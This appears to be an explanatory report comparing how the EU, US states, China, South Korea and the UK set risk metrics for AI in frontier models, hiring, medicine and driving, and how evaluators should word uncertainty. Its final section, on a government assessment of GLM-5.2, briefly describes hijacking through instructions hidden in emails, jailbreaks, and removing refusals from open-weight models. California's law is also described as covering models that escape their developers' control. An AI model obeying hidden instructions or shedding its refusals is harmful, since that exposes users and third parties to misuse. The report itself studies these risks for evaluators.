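The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion.

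These powers enforce the Act, not the Code. To fine a signatory whose safety margin was too small, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken its duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risk. The company's departure from the Code would be evidence of this.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

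The procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under the draft, the AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

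Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does, because regulators need people to read the reports and repeat some of the tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study in which the group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

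California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state their assessments of that risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) adds that developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

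The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has three parts:

- Scale: the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.
- Cause: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.
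- Likelihood: the risk is "foreseeable and material".

The third part, unlike the first, contains no numbers, so one developer could decide that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is material, while another could ignore anything below 1 in 100. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the California and New York laws both require developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Readers can therefore find out what threshold each company uses, but the company still chooses it.

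The other two parts exclude some very large harms. If a model helped criminals carry out a million scams costing $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the limit. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so the definition does not appear to cover a hacker who directs the model at every step. Most of the scenarios in SaferAI's cyber study involve people using AI to help with their attacks, so even an accurate estimate of those losses might not show whether the risk meets California's definition. Legislators also added exemptions for losses in share value and for information available in substantially the same form from a public source, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

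California also sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than some research does. An incident with 60 deaths meets California's definition but would be only "substantial" in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where a catastrophe means more than a million deaths. A developer that copied the study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks into a Californian report would be giving the probability of a different event.

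### New York and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose rules similar to California's from January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A developer can therefore use one risk assessment in both states, although New York will have its own oversight office, which could interpret "material" differently from California.

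Congress could override both laws, but it had passed no legislation on frontier models when Cooley compared the two states at the end of March 2026. By then, President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court sets the law aside. An evaluator should check for changes before citing either Act.

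### China's pass rates

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets numerical pass rates. The main text of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires that at least 90% of a sample of a model's output contain none of 31 types of risk. These include discrimination, breaches of privacy, harm to health and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

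An appendix describes how to test this. The tester should build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random for people to check, and draw at least 1,000 for automated checks. The model should reach 90% in both.

Under the appendix, a model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, with at least 300 questions of each kind. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so it cannot avoid those subjects entirely. These rates appear only in the appendix, which is "for reference". Under the main text, a model should refuse obviously extreme questions, but no rate is given.

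The standard applies the pass mark directly to the measured rate and does not require a confidence interval. With 1,000 independent questions, a service with a true pass rate of 89% would still reach 90% in the manual check about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would fall short about 12% of the time. An evaluator would need about 919 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 90%, meaning that the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval is at least 90%.

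Like most safety benchmarks, the standard counts every failure equally, so a high overall score can hide a complete failure on one type of risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 50 may concern age discrimination. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 but was otherwise perfect would score about 97.5%. The refusal test might also miss the problem, since as few as 20 of its 500 questions may concern age discrimination, and the model could fail all 20 and still have an expected score of 96%.

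The test bank has questions about every type of risk, but ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so a pass rate of 90% does not mean that one in ten answers they get is unsafe. The standard sets the required pass rate and the minimum size of the test, but the result depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Two developers with different banks can therefore both report 95% without having equally safe models.

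The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, such a standard may still be binding in practice when a regulator relies on it to decide whether to let a service operate. This one is meant to support the official filing and registration of AI services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, considers it unclear how far authorities can enforce its stricter provisions, given intense competition among Chinese developers.

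China has voluntary frameworks for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI published one with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards. If it crosses a "red line", which marks a risk that developers should not accept, its development or use should stop. These thresholds resemble the EU's tiers, but no regulator requires companies to adopt the framework. In September 2025, the committee behind GB/T 45654 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also voluntary and covers loss of control.

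### South Korea and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Like the EU's Act, the law requires this kind of process but doesn't set a maximum probability of harm.

The UK has no comparable law for general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' cooperation, but as of 2025 the institute had no regulation to enforce. General laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to companies that use the models.

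### One estimate under several laws

Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would add a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that causes $1.5 billion in damage. If the developer has signed the EU's Code, it could report these figures or convert them to a likelihood of "unlikely" and a severity of "high". It would then have to compare the model's hacking ability with the tier the developer has set, minus a safety margin.

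In California, the damage is large enough to count, but the developer would have to work out how much of the probability comes from attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and then decide whether that part is material. The estimate would not affect the Chinese pass rate, because a model can answer 97% of the test questions acceptably whatever the chance of such an attack. South Korea would expect the developer to assess and reduce the risk if the model is large enough, and the UK would leave the decision to the developer.

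The developer therefore cannot assume that a conclusion of "acceptable" under one legal system holds under another, even if it uses the same estimate in each. The table shows which parts of that conclusion the law or an official standard determines.

| Jurisdiction | Severity | Likelihood | Test pass rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No figure | No figure | None; signatories of the Code set measurable tiers | Partly: the Act requires up-to-date tests, including simulated attacks; the voluntary Code adds detail |
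| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure | None | Developer chooses and publishes its approach |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | None | Same as California |
| US federal law, as of March 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| China | No figure; the standard lists 31 types of risk | No figure | 90% for generated content, in a recommended standard; refusal rates for reference only | Question banks and sample sizes, for reference only |
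| South Korea | No figure | No figure | None | Partly: the developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| UK | None | None | None | None; testing is voluntary |

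## What do different jurisdictions require of AI used in hiring, medicine and driving?

Legislators struggle to name a risk metric for general-purpose models because these models can do harm in so many ways. When an AI system has one job, such as sorting job applications, reading scans or driving a car, legislators have a better idea of who might be harmed and how. Some laws on these systems name a metric, but few set a numerical limit.

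### Hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have had it audited for bias and told candidates about it, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results. The audit's metric is the impact ratio, another name for the selection-rate ratio. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* notes that the city's rules specify how to calculate it by sex, race and ethnicity.

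The auditor must also calculate the ratio for combinations of these groups, which can reveal a gap that the separate ratios for sex and race hide. Suppose a tool selects 10% of Black women, 30% of Black men, 30% of white women and 10% of white men, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants are then each selected at a rate of 20%, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. But the ratio for Black women is 0.33, because their 10% rate is divided by the 30% rate of the most selected groups.

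Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 80 of 200 women and 120 of 200 men score above the median, so the women's rate is 0.67 times the men's. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 17 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.18. The published ratio of 0.67 would be correct but a poor guide to who gets an interview.

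Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. A state audit in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city had found one. A missing bias audit summary is therefore weak evidence that an employer doesn't use such a tool.

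### The four-fifths guideline

The federal guidelines use the same ratio but add a threshold of 0.8. They usually apply it first to the whole selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will not normally examine each step. Suppose an AI tool passes 50% of one group and 30% of another, a ratio of 0.6, and interviewers then choose 20% of those who passed from the first group and 32% from the second. The overall selection rates are 10% and 9.6%, a ratio of 0.96. The agencies would not normally examine the AI tool separately, but the ratio of 0.6 would appear under New York's metric. The employer could also still lose in court, because the Supreme Court decided in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair overall result does not defeat a claim about one step.

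*Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that the four-fifths rule does not define discrimination in law and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. Raghavan and Kim also consider the rule crude because it flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

The guidelines rest on the idea of disparate impact under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. An employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers concluded on June 9 that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational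 way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would narrow it.

That would change which numbers matter. Suppose an AI tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. Without its penalty for employment gaps, it would select 265 and 235, a selection-rate ratio of 0.89. An evaluator would have to show that the version without the penalty picks equally good workers. Even if 80% of the 500 people each version selected did well in the job, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the employer to prevail if an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so this much uncertainty would count against the applicants.

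The opinion is not a court ruling. It does not amend Title VII or end claims by individuals or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But federal practice has already begun to change. On July 31, 2026, the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

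The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review (2026) reported that the agency had not yet issued one. Rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the guidelines. The 0.8 ratio is not a binding legal limit, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). An evaluator can still report the ratio, but should state the date and status of the guidelines beside it.

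### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

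The legislature dropped the parts of the old law that would have called for risk metrics. Companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and no longer have a specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by the day the new law takes effect (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so what companies must tell people may still change.

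### Discrimination law in the EU and UK

Neither EU nor UK law has an equivalent of the 0.8 threshold. Under both, an employer must justify an apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a "particular disadvantage". UK law requires the practice to be a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and EU law similarly requires it to be appropriate and necessary.

A ratio that passes the American four-fifths guideline can still oblige an employer in Britain to defend its practice, as a case about unfair dismissal shows. British employees once needed two years of service to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice said in 1999 that such figures did not by themselves appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. In 2000, a majority of the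 House of Lords found that this gap was enough, although the government had justified the rule.

The UK Supreme Court also decided in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group. Ethnic minority candidates had passed a civil service test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. An evaluator who finds a similar gap in an AI tool's results should report it even if the cause is unclear.

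| Place | Metric | Numerical limit | Consequence of a ratio of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | None | The employer publishes it |
| US federal guidelines, in doubt | Selection-rate ratio, with allowance for small samples | 0.8, as a guide | Agencies may treat it as evidence of adverse impact |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | None | None | The new law attaches no consequence to the ratio |
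| EU and UK | No fixed metric; statistics can show a disadvantage | None | The employer may have to justify the practice |

### Articles 9 and 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties to test hiring tools before anyone complains of discrimination. The Act classifies a use of AI as high-risk if it can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software for sorting CVs and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

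Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update the analysis with evidence from real use. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

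Suppose a company decides in advance that its CV-sorting tool may wrongly reject no more than 10% of qualified applicants in any group. In a test with 400 qualified applicants from one group, it rejects 36, or 9%. The tool passes if the company compares this estimate with the limit, but fails if it compares the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, which is 12%. Article 9 doesn't specify which to use, so the company should decide that in advance too. Otherwise, it could choose whichever lets the tool pass.

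The Act also leaves the choice of 10% to the company. For most hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the threshold before the tool goes on sale, though a regulator can challenge it later.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is mainly qualitative. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
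- which groups of people the system may affect, and what specific harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify the regulator of the results. None of these items requires a number, but measurements can inform them. If the CV-sorting tool rejects 9% of qualified applicants overall and 25% of those returning from parental leave, the assessment should list returning parents as an affected group and specify who will review their applications.

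The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services. It also covers organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. A city council that uses the CV-sorting tool would therefore have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

### The delay and the missing standards

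Companies do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and credit
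- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices

The fundamental rights assessment follows the Annex III timetable, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026), a guide written before the amendment passed.

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament's timeline describes the rest as still under development. A quality management standard can help a company organise its testing, but it doesn't specify whether wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants is acceptable.

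### Medical devices

Medical regulators have longer experience of judging numerical evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets many AI devices onto the market if the manufacturer shows they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. For a new type of device, the FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks.

The evidence required depends on what the device does. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, US regulations require the manufacturer to show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it, using measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Good results for the software alone would not be enough, since radiologists might ignore its correct warnings or trust its mistakes.

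The manufacturer must also test enough cases from important groups of patients to calculate confidence intervals for each group. The tumour-detection system that found 92 of 100 tumours has a 95% Wilson interval of 85% to 96% for its sensitivity. If only 20 of those tumours were in patients under 50, and the system found 18 of them, the interval for that group would be 70% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether the system works as well for younger patients.

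IDx-DR checks images for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting them. Before a trial of the device, its developers set targets of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. Among 819 patients, they measured 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA authorised the device in 2018. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the target.

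The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and any remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. The regulation does not set how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each earlier cancer diagnosis, so the manufacturer must argue that the trade-off benefits patients. The manufacturer must also specify and justify how much clinical evidence it needs. For riskier devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's case before the product goes on sale.

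Medical device manufacturers in the United States and Europe commonly use ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management. It requires them to define what risk they will accept, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce any risk that exceeds their criteria, and judge the overall risk that remains. Their criteria must take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk itself, because it covers products from thermometers to heart valves.

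Two manufacturers can follow ISO 14971 and reach opposite conclusions, because each sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose each sells software that reads scans alone and misses 8% of tumours, and 5 in 1,000 people screened have a tumour. The software then misses a tumour in 4 of every 10,000 people screened. A manufacturer that accepts up to 10 misses per 10,000 would pass its product, while one that accepts only 1 would have to improve it. Under ISO 14971 alone, the first could stop there. In the EU, it would still have to reduce the risk further if it could do so without losing more benefit than it gained. An evaluator who states that a device "conforms to ISO 14971" should therefore also give the manufacturer's criteria.

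### Driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for Britain's roads to become safer overall. The Act gives no crash rate for such drivers, and official statistics don't report them separately.

An evaluator would have to estimate a crash rate for careful drivers. Suppose people cause 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and those who are drunk, speeding or distracted cause 4 of the 10 while driving 5% of the miles. The other drivers cause 6 crashes in 95 million miles, or about 6.3 per 100 million. An automated car with a rate of 8 per 100 million would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. The result depends on which drivers the evaluator excludes, so the report should state the rule for excluding them.

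UN rules deal with narrower situations. In the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, often using shared UN regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If a slower car cuts in after being visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

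v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is based on braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for delay. If the automated car is going 60 km/h and the other 24 km/h, *v* is 10 and the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. A tester can check this on a track. But a car that passes may still handle other situations badly, so the regulation also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

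The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative overall rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers can use another metric if they show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate directly. At 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion kilometres, so manufacturers also need simulations, track tests and a safety argument.

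The AI Act leaves most regulation of AI used in driving to vehicle law. Article 9 does not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's type-approval rules for cars, though the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The United States has relied more on checks after vehicles reach the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and seat belts. The federal road safety agency collects reports of crashes involving automated driving and can require a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Some states, including California, also require permits. These rules do not set a national limit on how often an automated car may crash.

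Companies and researchers therefore often compare automated cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours, so a car could be three times as safe as average and still miss the EU's indicative figure. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it matches the American average, and software updates during that time could make the early miles less relevant. Crashes that injure people or set off airbags are much more common, so evaluators can compare those rates sooner. But to draw conclusions about deaths, they must assume that cars with fewer of these crashes also have fewer fatal ones.

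## How should an evaluator put uncertainty into words?

Many of these laws let whoever writes a risk estimate choose its wording. A regulator who reads that serious harm is "unlikely" may not know whether the evaluator meant a 30% or a 1% chance, or whether the judgement came from 10,000 tests or one person's guess.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate. Suppose two evaluators each estimate a 10% chance that a chatbot's advice will send a patient to hospital this year. The first has last year's records from 40 similar hospitals that used the same chatbot, and four of those hospitals had such a case. The second asked one doctor. A hospital can plan around the first estimate, but a little research would probably change the second one a lot.

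An evaluator who doesn't separate how likely a risk is from how confident they are in that estimate can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. "We have low confidence that the model can help someone make a weapon" might mean that the model probably can't, or that it probably can but only two people have tried. In the second case, the evaluator could write, "The model can probably help someone make a weapon, but our confidence in this is low because only two people have tried."

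Official bodies can have the same problem. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its Group 1, for things known to cause cancer. Tobacco is in the same group, although smoking is far more dangerous, because the groups are based on the strength of the evidence and not the size of the risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes much of the public alarm that followed to the agency's failure to make this clear.

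### Three fixed vocabularies

Some organisations fix the meaning of their probability words. The table compares the scales used by US intelligence agencies (in the directive ICD 203), UK intelligence analysts (the "probability yardstick") and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

| IPCC | US intelligence | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
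| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely or probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
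| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |

A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" to the IPCC, "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 3% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, which discourages analysts from arguing over whether a chance is 21% or 24%.

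None of the three scales works well for rare disasters. The IPCC's lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, and the American scale stops at 1%. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe has to give the number, because no term on these scales separates it from a chance a thousand times smaller.

All three organisations rate confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

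### How readers understand the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probabilities they thought the sentences meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. The answers also varied widely, partly with people's views on climate change. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range stood next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". An evaluator should therefore print the range at every use, since a table of definitions at the back of a report helps much less.

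An evaluator could also make a system sound safer, without changing the estimate, by saying it is "unlikely to fail" instead of "likely to work". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites averages from 20 studies of human readers, in which the numbers people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 85%, not 100%. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, they would take "unlikely" to mean about 15%. They would then infer a 30% chance of failure from "the filter is likely to work" but only 15% from "the filter is unlikely to fail".

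Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This favours giving a range rather than a verbal statement. The experiments used official statistics, so the effect might be different for a company describing the dangers of its own product.

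Some readers will also see a report only through an AI model's summary. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50, so readers learn very little when an evaluator writes that harm is "possible".

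The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked what number the word meant. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. These tests used the words without context, and a model may read "unlikely" differently in a sentence about explosives.

An evaluator drafting a report might ask a language model to put numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on this task by showing them simulated predictions and having them choose one of seven terms for likelihood and one of seven for uncertainty. The models mostly chose the same term when they saw the same prediction again, but their terms did not reliably follow the size of the numbers, and they did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Giving them the correct summary figures did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, so the result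 may understate what the best ones can do, but a person should still check each term a model chooses against its number.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

For example, in July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

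CAISI gives no range beside the word. An intelligence analyst following ICD 203 would read it as 55% to 80%, but CAISI does not say that it uses that standard. Some doubt is justified. GLM-5.2 outscored another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on six of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both scores. But on the seven where both scores have a margin of error, the gap was never more than about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so none of those seven benchmarks is enough on its own to show which model is better.

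The wording also varies within the report. In the summary, GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. In the section on hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email, GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than open-weight models in general. The second claim is stronger and compares GLM-5.2 with a broader group of models, but readers cannot tell whether CAISI intended the difference.

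CAISI's statement about a lower bound is better because readers learn which way the results could be wrong, and why. CAISI tested whether people could get past the model's refusals through prompts alone, and explains that users of an open-weight model can also remove the refusals from the model itself. The results are therefore a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Readers can rely on the finding that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, but its refusal of most openly malicious requests is only weak evidence that it is hard to misuse.

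The margins of error are harder to interpret. CAISI's charts of overall ability show 95% confidence intervals, while its charts of individual benchmarks show standard errors, which are about half as wide. The chart captions explain this, but the caption of the main results table does not define "±". Readers can work out that it means the standard error from one entry, 39.3 ± 2.9 on 285 hacking challenges, because the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 for that score.

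A reader who mistakes the ± figures for 95% intervals could draw the wrong conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5. If these were 95% intervals, they would be 89.4 to 93.4 and 94.0 to 97.0, and GPT-5.5 would look clearly better. The actual 95% intervals are about 87.5 to 95.3 and 92.6 to 98.4. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 9 points, so the models might be equally good.

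The oddest entry is GPT-5.5's score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a test of 30 mathematics problems. The simple formula gives an error of zero for any perfect score, but by the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 problems is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10% on similar problems. CAISI evidently ran the test more than once, since the scores in that row fit seven attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2's 98.6 ± 0.8, for example, matches 207 correct answers out of 210. The extra attempts add no new problems, so the 10% figure still applies. CAISI could have written "all 30 problems correct; accuracy on similar problems could be as low as 90%".

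For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai. The appendix includes a note that scores were 5% to 10% lower without this prompt. That difference is several times the standard errors of about 1 point printed beside GLM-5.2's scores, so the note is more useful than the "±" to readers who want to know how the model does with an ordinary prompt.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

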